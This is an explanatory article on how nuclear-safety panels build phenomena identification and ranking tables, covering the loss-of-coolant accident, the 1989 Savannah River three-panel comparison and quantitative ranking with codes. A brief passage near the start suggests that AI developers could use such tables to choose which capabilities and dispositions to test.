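# Phenomena identification and ranking tables, and their use for choosing which AI behaviours to test in isolation

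## What the tables are and how a panel draws one up

A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) is an expert panel's written judgement about one accident. The panel lists everything that could plausibly change the accident's outcome and ranks each item by its effect on safety. Later panels also rank each item by how well engineers understand it. Nuclear regulators and laboratories have used the procedure since the late 1980s, mainly to decide which experiments to pay for and which parts of a computer model need work. The phenomena include processes, such as the sudden boiling of water when its pressure drops, and conditions, such as the water level in a tank or the power of the core at the moment a pipe breaks.

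The procedure may be useful outside nuclear engineering. Developers of AI systems also have to choose what to test, because they can test far fewer capabilities and dispositions (what a system can do and what it tends to do) than might matter once the system is in use. A ranking table would make that choice explicit. The procedure's main weakness would remain, however, because a panel can rank only what someone has thought to list.

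### Why engineers have to calculate the accident

The first tables dealt with the loss-of-coolant accident. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure past the fuel, which is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops sharply, and much of the water boils into steam and escapes through the break. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the cladding gets hotter until an emergency core cooling system brings in fresh water. Engineers divide a large-break accident into three phases. During blowdown the vessel empties, during refill the emergency water collects in the bottom of the vessel, and during reflood it rises through the core and cools the rods. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (Gol-Mohamad,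 Modarres and Mosleh, 2006) gives about 12 seconds for blowdown, about 20 for refill and 20 to 300 for reflood.

Cladding that gets too hot reacts with steam, turns brittle and gives off hydrogen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore caps its temperature at 2200°F (1477 K) and its oxidation at 17% of the wall thickness. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) lists these limits along with others on hydrogen, core shape and long-term cooling. Nobody can test directly whether a plant would stay within them, because breaking the largest pipe of a working power station would endanger the station, and the result would hold for only one size of break and one state of the fuel. The current federal regulation, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), does not require such a test and instead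 applies the limits to the cooling system's *calculated* performance after a postulated accident.

The calculation runs on a large computer code, which divides the plant into a few hundred or a few thousand volumes and solves the equations for mass, energy and momentum in each one at each small time step. Those equations don't give some of the quantities the code needs, such as how fast a hot rod loses heat to a mixture of steam and droplets. That rate comes from a correlation, an equation with constants fitted to measurements. A correlation holds for the conditions of the experiments behind it. NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide for plant owners, warns against using one outside that range, and analysts who do so must add the effect to the uncertainty of the result.

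So the codes depend on two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, or a few, from the rest of the plant, using a setup such as a single heated tube with steam flowing past it. An integral test lets many phenomena interact, as they would in the whole system. Idaho National Laboratory's history of its own work includes both kinds. Small, carefully instrumented experiments yielded models of single processes, which programmers built into a code called RELAP. Two integral facilities, Semiscale and the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), were then used to test the code's predictions. LOFT had a real uranium core of 50 megawatts (thermal), but it was still a 1/60-scale model of a commercial plant, with one cooling loop representing three.

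Most of this evidence has a problem of scale, as one phenomenon from the 1988 work shows. Emergency water enters the reactor vessel near the top of the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core. Steam rushing up the gap can sweep the water around and out through the break before it reaches the core, which engineers call bypass. Boyack and colleagues report that analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared the NRC's code TRAC with downcomer experiments at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 scale and with others at full size. TRAC predicted more water reaching the bottom of the vessel than was measured at the small scales, but less than was measured at full size. Someone with only the small-scale results would therefore have wrongly concluded that the code overestimated the cooling system's performance in a real plant.

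A full-size downcomer is still a separate-effects rig, and it was affordable because it left out the rest of the reactor. Integral facilities are nearly always small, and Boyack and colleagues treat results from them as supporting evidence only, because good agreement in a small facility does not transfer directly to a full-size plant. They still want integral tests, in case studying the parts separately misses a problem.

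### The rule of 1988

Until 1988, a US plant owner had to analyse the accident using a method from January 1974, set out in Appendix K to the federal regulations. It prescribed pessimistic assumptions, such as 1.2 times the standard value for decay heat. In an early study, removing five groups of such assumptions one after another lowered the calculated peak temperature during reflood by about 700°F (390 K). The assumptions restricted how owners could run their reactors, and the NRC later said they diverted effort to analyses "with assumptions known to be nonphysical".

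The amended rule appeared in the Federal Register (1988), the US government's journal of regulations, on 16 September 1988 and took effect a month later. Owners could keep the old Appendix K method. They could also use a best-estimate code, which aims to predict what would really happen, if they quantified the uncertainty of its answer and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. This made the uncertainty estimate considerably more important, because a best-estimate calculation includes only the margin that its analysts can justify. Under Appendix K, several hundred degrees of extra margin might cover an effect that everyone had overlooked, though no one had designed the margin for that purpose.

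The NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty method (CSAU) to quantify the uncertainty of a code with thousands of inputs, which had been an open problem. The method has fourteen steps. Steps 1 and 2 fix the accident scenario and the plant, and step 3 is the ranking table. In the remaining steps, analysts freeze a version of the code and check it against experiments, chosen partly to cover the processes the table ranks high. They then vary the uncertain inputs and combine the effects into one statement about peak cladding temperature. Boyack and colleagues explain that the method ranks processes because it was impractical to quantify the uncertainty of every process in the accident, and the processes do not all influence the plant equally.

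According to the Federal Register, two groups of reviewers commented favourably on the method on the whole, but some members doubted that anyone could carry out a complete demonstration. The ranking step nevertheless came to be used beyond the method. Wilson and Boyack (1998), in *The role of the PIRT process in experiments, code development and code applications*, reviewed a decade of applications and presented the step as a general procedure for deciding what a safety code must be able to model and in what order of importance. Most later panels follow some version of their steps.

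### From the objective to the list

The number of steps varies between versions of the procedure, but their order is much the same. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues condense the procedure into eight steps, while *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident*, a paper by Japanese engineers, adapts it into ten.

A panel begins by writing down the decision the table will inform, because the ranks make sense only in relation to it. At Fukushima, radiation kept engineers from measuring where the molten fuel had gone, so they had to estimate its position with an accident code. Their objective was to find out which phenomena the code still lacked. The sponsor also has to decide who sits on the panel. For the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a planned gas-cooled reactor, the NRC and the US Department of Energy assembled 25 experts from laboratories, universities and foreign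 institutes in 2007. Idaho National Laboratory's *NGNP Licensing Strategy Support* records that reactor vendors explained their designs but had no vote, so the panel could draw on their knowledge without letting them rate the risks of their own reactors.

The panel next specifies the plant and the scenario in detail. A phenomenon that dominates a large pipe break may hardly matter in a small one, and two reactors of the same type can differ in the number of loops or the direction of flow through the core. Panels have difficulty covering several designs or accidents at once, so each table normally covers one design and one accident. The Fukushima engineers used unit 3 as their base case, because it seemed to have gone through most of the typical stages of a severe accident, and added particular events from units 1 and 2.

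The panel then chooses the figure of merit, the measurable safety quantity against which it will judge importance. For a loss-of-coolant accident this is usually peak cladding temperature. The choice determines many of the ranks in advance, since an effect can produce hydrogen without changing the peak temperature. It also involves a compromise between the measure the panel would prefer and the data available. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues (1989), in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, considered four candidates for the first seconds after a complete pipe break in a government reactor at the Savannah River Site. The least restrictive required the fuel to keep a shape that water could still cool. They doubted that experiments could ever supply enough data to judge this, so they chose an earlier warning sign, the first appearance of significant steam bubbles.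 Data for that already existed or soon would.

Once the quantity is fixed, the panel divides the accident into phases and the plant into components. Steam binding, a build-up of steam pressure that holds back the rising water, matters only during reflood, and a single rank for the whole accident would hide that. The Fukushima table had four time phases and sixteen subsystems. The phases and components form a grid, and the panel can go through it cell by cell, asking what might happen in that part of the plant at that stage. This grid is the procedure's main built-in safeguard against omissions. It works well for processes that belong to a particular place and time, and presumably less well for those that arise between two components or carry over from one phase to the next.

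The panel then lists the plausible phenomena. In the Fukushima procedure, "plausible" means that an item may have some influence on the figure of merit. This threshold is deliberately low, because the panel narrows the list later by ranking the items. Panel members draw on experimental data, code calculations and their own experience, all of which are biased towards effects that somebody has already measured or modelled.

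A panel's list of phenomena may be incomplete. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues compared several tables for one type of accident, a large break in similar four-loop reactors, and found the lists so different that they called it a serious issue for the procedure. (Three panels that ranked one pipe break at Savannah River in 1989 also disagreed, and not only about which phenomena to list.) Part of the difference comes from how panels define and group the entries. Early panels listed mostly physical processes, while later ones added starting conditions and the behaviour of components, and one panel may use four rows for what another puts in one. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues propose a shared handbook, building on a matrix of 67 phenomena from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. A handbook would keep one panel from missing what another had already found, but it could do little about an effect that no panel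 had found. If every panel worked from it, there would also be fewer independent lists in which such an effect might turn up.

### From the ranks to the tests

The panel then gives each phenomenon an importance rank, based on how strongly it judges the phenomenon to affect the figure of merit. The common scale is high for a dominant effect, medium for a moderate one and low for a small one. Some panels add "not applicable". Hanson and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 9, with 1 to 3 counting as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as high.

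The numbers came from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which relies on people being better at comparing two things than at ranking twenty. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues say judgement starts to fail once a group has more than four or five items. So the panel ranks the components against one another, and then the phenomena within each component. A calculation weights the phenomenon ranks by the component ranks, flags judgements that contradict each other, and puts every phenomenon on one scale for the whole plant. This makes the panel's ranks consistent. To check that they are also correct, Hanson and colleagues recommend comparing the experts' ranks with selected code runs.

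Early tables ranked only importance, as in the CSAU demonstration and the Savannah River tables of 1989. Analysts assessed the uncertainty of the important items in later steps. Panels added a second rank, for knowledge, when they began using the tables for more purposes. It records how well the panel thinks engineers understand and can predict the phenomenon. The Fukushima engineers graded it as known, partially known or unknown. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues use decay heat to show why this rank is needed. Decay heat has a very large effect on cladding temperature, so any panel ranks it high in importance, but physicists can calculate it accurately, and another experiment on it would teach little. Some panels grade knowledge and others grade uncertainty, so a reader should check whether "high" means well understood or poorly understood. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues use both scales within one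 paper.

Each rank needs a written reason so that someone outside the panel can reopen the judgement when new data arrive. An experimenter can tell what to build from a finished row, such as this one from the 2007 exercise for the gas-cooled reactor. The phenomenon is coolant bypass flow, which is gas that slips through the gaps between graphite blocks instead of passing the fuel. The figures of merit are the time that the fuel spends at high temperature and the fraction of it that fails. The panel ranked importance high because the flow helps to set the fuel's maximum temperature. It ranked knowledge low because the flow changes as the blocks shift, nobody has a way to measure it, and engineers would first need to understand how the graphite shrinks and swells.

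The choice of tests depends on both ranks. Idaho National Laboratory screened the findings of all five panels in that exercise for items with high importance and low knowledge and put them in a table of first-priority issues. The other combinations are less urgent. Important phenomena that are well understood need careful calculation more than new experiments. Those ranked low in both importance and knowledge can usually wait if the importance rank is correct, but a panel that understands a phenomenon poorly may wrongly rank it as unimportant.

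The procedure is still used in much the same form. NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes three exercises between 2019 and 2024 on new kinds of nuclear fuel. Each began with a defined issue and a literature review. A panel then brainstormed possible challenges and ranked them by how much was known about them and how much they mattered for safety. The NRC used the first exercise to help write its interim guidance on chromium-coated cladding.

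### Why importance alone misleads

A small piece of arithmetic makes the case for the second rank. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a code predicts peak cladding temperature *T*, and that the prediction depends on several phenomena, each represented by an input whose true value nobody knows exactly. Write *s* for the sensitivity of *T* to one input, in kelvins per unit, and *u* for the uncertainty (standard deviation) of that input. An error of size *u* in the input then shifts the prediction by about *s* × *u*. If the errors are independent and small enough for the response to be roughly linear, their squares add up:

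variance of *T* ≈ (*s*₁*u*₁)² + (*s*₂*u*₂)² + …

The importance rank is a rough judgement of *s*, and the knowledge rank is a rough judgement of *u*. How much uncertainty a test can reduce depends on the product of *s* and *u*.

For example, if phenomenon A has a sensitivity of 100 K per unit and an uncertainty of 0.1, it contributes (100 × 0.1)², or 100 K², to the variance of the prediction. If phenomenon B has a sensitivity of only 40 K per unit but an uncertainty of 1, it contributes (40 × 1)², or 1,600 K². The total variance is 1,700 K², and the standard deviation is its square root, about 41 K.

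B should be tested first, although A has the stronger effect on the temperature and a panel that ranked importance alone would put A first. An experiment that removed all of A's uncertainty would reduce the standard deviation only from 41 K to 40 K. Removing all of B's uncertainty would reduce it to 10 K, and even halving B's uncertainty would reduce it to about 22 K.

In a real accident, the effects of different phenomena may not simply add up as they do in this sum. Two phenomena can reinforce each other, so that the pair is dangerous even though neither looks dangerous alone, and a table with one row per phenomenon has no natural place for the pair. The CSAU group allowed for this in its calculations. Of the 184 peak temperatures it computed with TRAC, 22 came from runs in which a single input varied, and 162 came from runs in which two, three or four inputs varied together. But the group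 could combine only inputs it had already selected, and it had based that selection on the ranking table.

### The term that is missing from the sum

Suppose there is a third phenomenon, C, that nobody on the panel has thought of, with a sensitivity of 50 K per unit and an uncertainty of 1. In the real plant it adds 2,500 K² to the variance, more than A and B together, and the true standard deviation is about 65 K. The analysts still report 41 K, because their sum has no term for C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they will say that the temperature has a 95% chance of staying less than 68 K above the central estimate, when the correct figure is about 107 K. An auditor could check the table line by line and find no fault, because the arithmetic is right and every rank has a written reason.

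Testing makes the gap wider:

| State of the programme | Standard deviation that the analysts report | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 41 K | 65 K |
| After a perfect test of A | 40 K | 64 K |
| After a perfect test of B | 10 K | 51 K |

At the outset, the true uncertainty is about one and a half times the reported uncertainty. After the best available experiment, it is five times the reported uncertainty. The experiment on B improved the prediction, so it was worth doing, but the analysts' confidence grew much faster than their accuracy. If C acts in every accident and always in the same direction, the central estimate is also wrong.

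Ranking a phenomenon too low does similar harm to leaving it out. Analysts will probably give it a fixed value with no uncertainty, so it too adds nothing to the total uncertainty. But the table still records the phenomenon, its rank and the reason for that rank, so someone who later learns that the rank is wrong can challenge it.

Analysts can also allow for an effect that they cannot model, provided they know about it. TRAC could not represent nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water. The CSAU group noticed this defect because the panel had ranked non-condensable gas among the important phenomena, so it estimated a bound by hand and added 18°F to the calculated peaks during reflood. It did the same for steam binding, adding a further 106°F to the last temperature peak. After all such corrections, the group estimated a 95% probability that the cladding would stay below 1572°F (1129 K),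 well under the limit of 2200°F. NRC's 1989 guide normally calls for analysts to count the effect of ignoring a phenomenon as part of the model's uncertainty instead of adding a fixed correction.

If the panel had left steam binding off its list, the last of the three temperature peaks would have been 106°F lower, at 1466°F. The blowdown peak, at 1557°F, would then have been the highest, and the overall maximum would have dropped by only 15°F. That omission would have done little damage, because the blowdown peak was nearly as high and the margin to the limit was large. This is known only because the panel listed steam binding and quantified its effect. When an effect is missing, nobody can tell from the table whether it would have raised the maximum by 15°F or several hundred. In practice, experiments or trouble at a plant have revealed such effects, as with the chemical debris that a research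 plan for reactor sumps left out.

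## Savannah River, 1989: three panels rank one pipe break

Most ranking tables come from a single panel, so a reader can't tell how much the ranks depend on who was on the panel. An exercise at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina gives some idea, because three panels separately ranked the phenomena in the same pipe break at the same reactor. Hanson and colleagues published part of the comparison entry by entry, with the panels' stated reasons for changing ranks.

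L-Reactor was a production reactor, meaning it made nuclear materials for the government rather than electricity. According to *Development of a phenomena identification and ranking table*, a conference summary of the work, such reactors came under closer scrutiny in the United States after the Chernobyl accident. Engineers considered them inherently safer than the Chernobyl design, but the Department of Energy still had to demonstrate their safety margins. It used CSAU, the NRC's method for commercial power stations, and the ranking exercise covered the first three steps of that method.

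### The accident and its two phases

In L-Reactor, six loops each pumped about 95,000 litres of water a minute into the water plenum, a disc-shaped chamber above the core, 5.3 m across and 22 cm high. The water ran down through the fuel assemblies into the moderator tank, a cylinder about 5 m wide and 5.8 m high, and left through nozzles at the bottom. An emergency system could inject water into four of the six loops.

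The panels considered the most demanding version of the accident, in which a pipe breaks completely and water can pour out of both ends. The break is in one of the four loops that have an emergency injection point, and a second injection point also fails, leaving two.

The first phase lasts about two seconds. Flow to the worst-placed fuel assemblies drops before the safety rods have shut down the chain reaction. If the reactor is running above a certain power, water in the narrow fuel channels starts to boil, and the bubbles obstruct the channels and reduce the flow further. Engineers call this flow instability, and if it continues, some of the fuel melts. The instability begins one second after the break in the timeline that Hanson and colleagues drew up for the panels.

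Air starts to enter at about 12 seconds, and the emergency flow has peaked by 25 seconds. The concern in this second phase is whether enough water reaches every assembly. Local boiling can restrict the flow, and air carried along with the water both reduces the flow and weakens cooling at the fuel surface. Eventually the emergency water flowing in balances the water escaping through the break, and the tank level holds steady until the emergency reservoir runs out or someone isolates the break.

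Each phase needed its own safety criterion. For the flow-instability phase, Hanson and colleagues chose the first significant steam bubbles from these four candidates:

| Candidate criterion | How much it would restrict reactor power | Experimental data to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel keeps a shape that water can cool | Least | Probably never enough |
| Maximum surface temperature of the fuel | Second least | Probably never enough |
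| First significant steam bubbles | Possibly more than necessary | Available or soon to be |
| First boiling at the fuel surface | Far more than necessary | Available |

For the emergency-cooling phase, they chose dry-out, the point at which liquid water no longer covers the fuel surface. They cautiously defined it as a wall temperature 10°C above boiling point. They recognised that fuel might safely go somewhat beyond dry-out, but doubted that evidence to prove this would be readily available.

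Both choices are cautious because they set the limit well before any fuel is damaged. They also narrow what the panels could find. A phenomenon that matters only after bubbles have formed, such as melting fuel blocking a neighbouring channel, cannot change when bubbles first appear. The panel would be right to rank it low in the flow-instability phase, however dangerous it was. Anyone who later used the table to argue about melting fuel would be relying on ranks assigned for a different purpose.

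### How independent the panels were

The first panel was a technical group set up to advise the whole programme, with members from universities, industry and national laboratories other than Savannah River. The second consisted of senior analysts at Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. The third came from the Savannah River Laboratory and included experimenters and operations staff as well as analysts. Some members of different panels talked to one another, but only to share design information, simulation results, experimental data and the general objectives and format of the tables.

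Hanson and colleagues take the differences between the resulting tables as proof that the panels were independent. The differences do show that no panel copied another, but the panels may still have been prone to the same mistakes, because all three could draw on the same simulations and experiments. Three of the seven people the paper names as members of the technical group also came from the Idaho laboratory, which had supplied all the members of another panel. The technical group drew up one of the three tables, then compared all three and settled the final ranks.

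### Turning comparisons into weights

The organisers checked and combined each panel's ranks with the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Boyack and colleagues had used it alongside direct expert opinion for the large pipe break in the CSAU demonstration.

In this technique, a panel compares items two at a time, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 phenomena. If the panel first sorts the phenomena into four components of five each, it needs only 46 comparisons: six between the components and ten within each.

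In *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems*, Dimenna and Larson describe how the Idaho laboratory adapted the technique for reactors. The panel gives each comparison a number. On the usual scale, 1 means the two items are equally important, 3 means the first is weakly more important, 5 strongly, 7 demonstrably and 9 absolutely. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if P scores 3 against Q, Q scores 1/3 against P.

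The following example is an illustration with invented judgements. A panel gives P a 3 against Q and a 5 against R, and gives Q a 3 against R:

| | P | Q | R | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Q | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| R | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector. Multiplying this set of numbers by the table scales them all by the same factor, the largest eigenvalue, written λ. For a table of three items, each weight is also the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three roots. Here the roots are 2.47, 1.00 and 0.41, which add up to 3.87 before rounding.

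These judgements contradict one another slightly. If P is three times as important as Q, and Q three times as important as R, then P should be nine times as important as R, but the panel said five. In a perfectly consistent table, λ equals the number of items, here 3. In this one it is about 3.04. The consistency index is the excess divided by the number of items minus one:

(3.04 − 3) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.02

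The consistency ratio is the index divided by its average for randomly filled tables of the same size. That average is about 0.58 for three items, so the ratio here is about 0.03. In *AHP Version 5.1 User's Manual*, the guide to the Idaho laboratory's software, Watkins and Ghan generally accept a ratio below 0.1 and point out that, despite its name, the ratio measures inconsistency. If the panel had said that R was five times as important as P, its judgements would have been circular, with each item more important than one of the others and less important than the other, and the ratio would have been about 1.6.

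A table can pass this check despite containing a fairly large contradiction. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues give an example from their own ranking of the phenomena in a pipe break at the LOFT test reactor. They judged phase separation in the space above the core to be nine times as important as countercurrent flow and three times as important as entrainment, the carrying of droplets by steam. Entrainment should therefore be three times as important as countercurrent flow, but they judged the two equal. The table's consistency ratio is still about 0.06, well within the limit.

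### Combining the components and the phenomena

A phenomenon that dominates an unimportant component may matter little to the reactor, so the calculation weights each phenomenon by its component's importance. Dimenna and Larson first rescale the weights within each component so that the strongest phenomenon gets 1. Otherwise, a phenomenon in a component with ten would look less important than a similar one in a component with three, because the component's weight would be split among more entries. Rescaling somewhat overstates the importance of weak phenomena, which Dimenna and Larson accept because analysts generally drop low-ranked items anyway.

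Suppose, again as an illustration, that the fuel assembly, the water plenum and the heat exchanger have weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, and that the phenomena within the fuel assembly have the same three weights. Dividing each weight by the largest gives 1, 0.41 and 0.16.

| Phenomenon | Component weight | Weight within component | Product | With the top item set to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in the fuel assembly | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 9 |
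| Second in the fuel assembly | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| Weakest in the fuel assembly | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Strongest in the water plenum | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| Strongest in the heat exchanger | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

No phenomenon can count for more than its component, so the most important phenomenon in the heat exchanger ranks level with the least important one in the fuel assembly. If the panel has underrated the heat exchanger, it has also underrated every phenomenon in it, including those it assessed correctly at the lower level, and the consistency ratio does not detect the error.

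The choice of scale also affects the result. Dimenna and Larson tried the technique on three imaginary cars, keeping the verbal judgements the same but changing the numbers attached to them. The cars scored 0.53, 0.23 and 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 9, and 0.43, 0.29 and 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the two lower-scoring cars swapped ranks. Dimenna and Larson consider such small differences meaningless and were more concerned that the longer scale tends to obscure items of medium or low importance. Watkins and Ghan recommend the shorter scale, with 2 and 4 reserved for compromises when experts disagree.

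Thomas Saaty, who devised the technique, described it as a way of measuring intangibles, for which the human mind is the only instrument (Saaty, 2013). That description suits the comfort of a car better than the flow of water, because an experiment or a calculation could in principle measure most of the phenomena on a reactor panel's list. The panel's weights stand in for measurements that nobody has made yet. Dimenna and Larson write that the technique adds information only by leading analysts to consider interactions they might have neglected, and that someone must still judge whether the final ranks are reasonable.

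### Where the panels disagreed

Hanson and colleagues counted a disagreement as significant if the ranks fell into different classes (low, medium or high) and also differed by more than a point or so. Their published comparison is an extract from the flow-instability phase. It has 24 entries for the fuel assembly and the water plenum, and only three of them carry a rank from every panel:

| Phenomenon | Technical group | Idaho | Savannah River | Final rank |
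|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing in the fuel assembly | 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Pressure distribution in the water plenum | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Dissolved gas in the fuel assembly | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The panels did not all choose the same class for any of the three components. The sample is small, and the organisers may have picked these components because they showed how disagreements arose. The 21 entries with missing ranks are also hard to interpret, because a blank can mean that a panel either overlooked the phenomenon or included it under another heading. Still, azimuthal heat transfer (heat moving around the fuel tube rather than through it) entered the final table with a rank of 5 although only one panel had ranked it. Without that panel, the item might not have been on the list.

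The panels' ranks differed most on flashing, the sudden boiling of water as its pressure drops, among the items that ended up near the top. The Savannah River panel had given it 3 because its members thought it unlikely to happen within the first two seconds. They agreed to a 9 "pending" confirmation. The final table shows this provisional 9 the same way as the 9 for boiling at the fuel surface, which the panels that ranked it had nearly agreed on from the start. The table had no knowledge column to record that one of the three panels doubted flashing would occur.

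A knowledge rank might also have helped with pressure distribution. The Idaho panel had ranked it 9, but later concluded that trouble with a computer code in another task had unduly influenced its judgement. The panel then agreed with the others. Hanson and colleagues say a key feature of the procedure is that panels consciously reject such influence. But difficulty in calculating something is fair evidence that engineers understand it poorly, and the Idaho analysts could record that evidence only under importance because their table had no column for knowledge.

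The Savannah River panel made a different kind of error, in effect counting system-wide importance twice. It ranked the flow of water in the septifoils, the housings of the control rods, at 9, and later lowered this to 2. Its members explained that when a phenomenon occurred in many components, they had tended to rank it high in all of them, although the calculation was supposed to work out its system-wide importance afterwards. Effects that occur everywhere are awkward to rank in any table divided into components. In Dimenna and Larson's own example, a reactor that has lost the feedwater to its steam generators, steam voids receive the top rank of 9 in component after component during the long cooldown.

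Some of the differences came from how finely a panel had divided the physics. The comparison originally had separate entries for boiling heat transfer (ranked 3), critical heat flux (ranked 4) and boiling at the fuel surface. The technical group merged these and one other entry into a single item ranked 9. In another case it merged an item ranked 6 with one that two panels had ranked 5 and 3, and ranked the result 7. So a panel can judge the physics correctly and still give an important phenomenon low ranks, by splitting it into parts that each look minor. Readers can check for this by considering what rank related entries would get if merged.

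### Keeping the highest rank

Technical argument settled most of the disagreements. In the few cases where it didn't, the technical group kept the disputed phenomenon on the list and gave it the highest rank any panel had proposed.

The rule guards against two panels overruling a third that has noticed a danger they missed. A majority vote would discard the third panel's correct judgement, and an average would pull its score down. Flashing would have averaged 6.7, on the border between medium and high.

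The rule reduces the chance of underrating an important phenomenon but produces more needless high ranks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each panel has a 30% chance of ranking a given important phenomenon too low and a 10% chance of ranking a given unimportant one high. If the panels' errors are independent, the chance that all three underrate the important one is 0.3³, or about 3%, but the chance that at least one overrates the unimportant one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. On a list with 30 unimportant items, the rule would produce about eight needless high ranks, compared with three from a single panel. Each may lead to an experiment or a long analysis, which would leave less money for other items on the list.

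This gain depends on the panels making different mistakes. If they all rely on simulations that omit the same effect, the chance that all three underrate it stays at 30%, and their remaining errors are no less harmful. Adding panels also produces more needless high ranks, because one panel's overestimate is enough to give an effect a high rank.

The rule applied only where the panels failed to agree. When they did agree, they could lower a rank, as they did for pressure distribution and the septifoils, or remove entries. They had originally listed four phenomena in the reactor's vent paths, with ranks from 1 to 3, but deleted the whole component after deciding that a momentary vacuum in the moderator tank mattered little in the first two seconds. This was probably right, but a rank of 1 would have taken almost no effort and would have kept the judgement in the table, where a later reader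 could question it.

The entries ranked 5 to 9 made up about 27% of the plausible list. Hanson and colleagues call them the dominant phenomena and regard the share as evidence that the procedure focuses later work efficiently. Analysts could save work by concentrating their uncertainty calculations on these entries. However, the cut-off between 4 and 5 runs through the middle of the medium class, and the panels had treated a difference of one point as insignificant. The items ranked 4, which include the width of the fuel channel's gap and flashing in the moderator tank, could therefore as easily have been ranked 5. The percentage is also a share of only the phenomena that somebody listed, so it doesn't show how many were missing.

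### Different tables for the same accident in other plants

The Savannah River panels worked at the same time, on the same reactor and from the same instructions. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues compared three lists for a large break in similar four-loop reactors, made by panels with much less in common. One came from the original CSAU demonstration, one from the reactor vendor AREVA, and one from work by Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute.

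The shortest list, from CSAU, has 18 entries, and the longest, from Westinghouse, has 30. All three lists include the flow out of the break, the bypass of emergency water and steam binding. Only the CSAU list has a heading for how the pumps behave when steam and water pass through them together. Only AREVA's includes the start of the emergency diesel generator and the effect of the spacers that hold the fuel rods apart. Only Westinghouse's covers what happens after the cladding bursts, when pieces of fuel can shift inside the swollen tube.

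The panels' lists may differ for reasons other than oversight. AREVA's physical entries are listed as *dominant* parameters, so an effect that is absent may have been on an earlier list and ranked low. The panels also worked years apart, on methods built around different codes, and counted different things as phenomena. Much of Westinghouse's list, for example, consists of quantities that an analyst can set in a calculation, such as the temperature of the emergency water. Whatever the reason, test programmes based on different lists would still differ.

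The two comparisons suggest that panels can agree on a core of obvious phenomena, but that agreement weakens quickly outside it. The Savannah River evidence is stronger because the panels considered the same accident at the same plant. It also shows why a published table looks more certain than the judgements behind it, because the final version has one number where the panels had two or three.

A single number for a phenomenon's importance can mislead even when everyone agrees on it, because importance can change during an accident. In the LOFT exercise, Gol-Mohamad and colleagues found that the weight of the heat stored in the fuel fell from 0.74 during blowdown to 0.07 during reflood, while the weight of decay heat rose from 0.06 to 0.36. Two panels that divided the accident differently, or had different phases in mind, could defensibly rank these two heat sources in opposite orders. Gol-Mohamad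 and colleagues had few experts available and offered these weights only as a demonstration.

### Ranking by running the code

Buongiorno and Yurko (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, argue that a computer should do the ranking when an analyst wants to know the uncertainty of a code's output. The analyst has to vary the inputs on which that output depends, and these may not be the ones that experts consider important in the real plant. Buongiorno and Yurko therefore propose ranking the processes by their effect on the code's output.

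*Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Buongiorno and Yurko, 2012) describes the quantitative version, which has two steps. The top-down step uses the code's governing equations, with every parameter at its normal value, to find which phenomena control the system's response. This is fast because it doesn't require many complete runs. The bottom-up step examines the correlations for those phenomena to find the parameters that contribute most to the uncertainty. A statistical screening then removes parameters that have little influence. Buongiorno and Yurko demonstrated the procedure with RELAP5 on a total loss of feedwater, the same kind of accident that Dimenna and Larson had ranked by judgement.

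This approach removes several of the problems seen at Savannah River. Two analysts with the same code and the same inputs should get the same ranks, and nobody has to remember whether a rank applies to a component or to the whole system. But because the top-down step uses normal values, an effect that is negligible at those values and grows suddenly past some threshold could fail the first screening, and the later steps would never examine it.

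Martin (2011), in *Quantifying Phenomenological Importance in Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Analyses*, used calculation to check expert judgement rather than replace it. He identified the uncertain inputs that most influenced the results of a sample problem for AREVA's large-break method, then compared them with the original CSAU table. Such a comparison can show that experts ranked a phenomenon too high or too low, provided the code models that phenomenon properly.

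The Idaho panel's experience shows where the two kinds of ranking conflict. Hanson and colleagues wanted panels to ignore the code's behaviour, whereas Buongiorno and Yurko base the ranks on it. Both approaches are reasonable because the tables serve different purposes. An expert table lists what a code should be able to model, and a panel can complete it before anyone has chosen a code. A quantitative table shows what one existing code's answer depends on.

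A quantitative table can't show the importance of a phenomenon that the code leaves out. A phenomenon with no term in the equations has no size to compare and no parameter to vary, so its calculated importance is zero, however much it matters in the plant. TRAC, for example, could not represent dissolved nitrogen, so more runs would not have moved it up the ranking. When experts rank a phenomenon high but its calculated rank is low, it takes an experiment to tell whether the experts overestimated it or the code lacks the physics.

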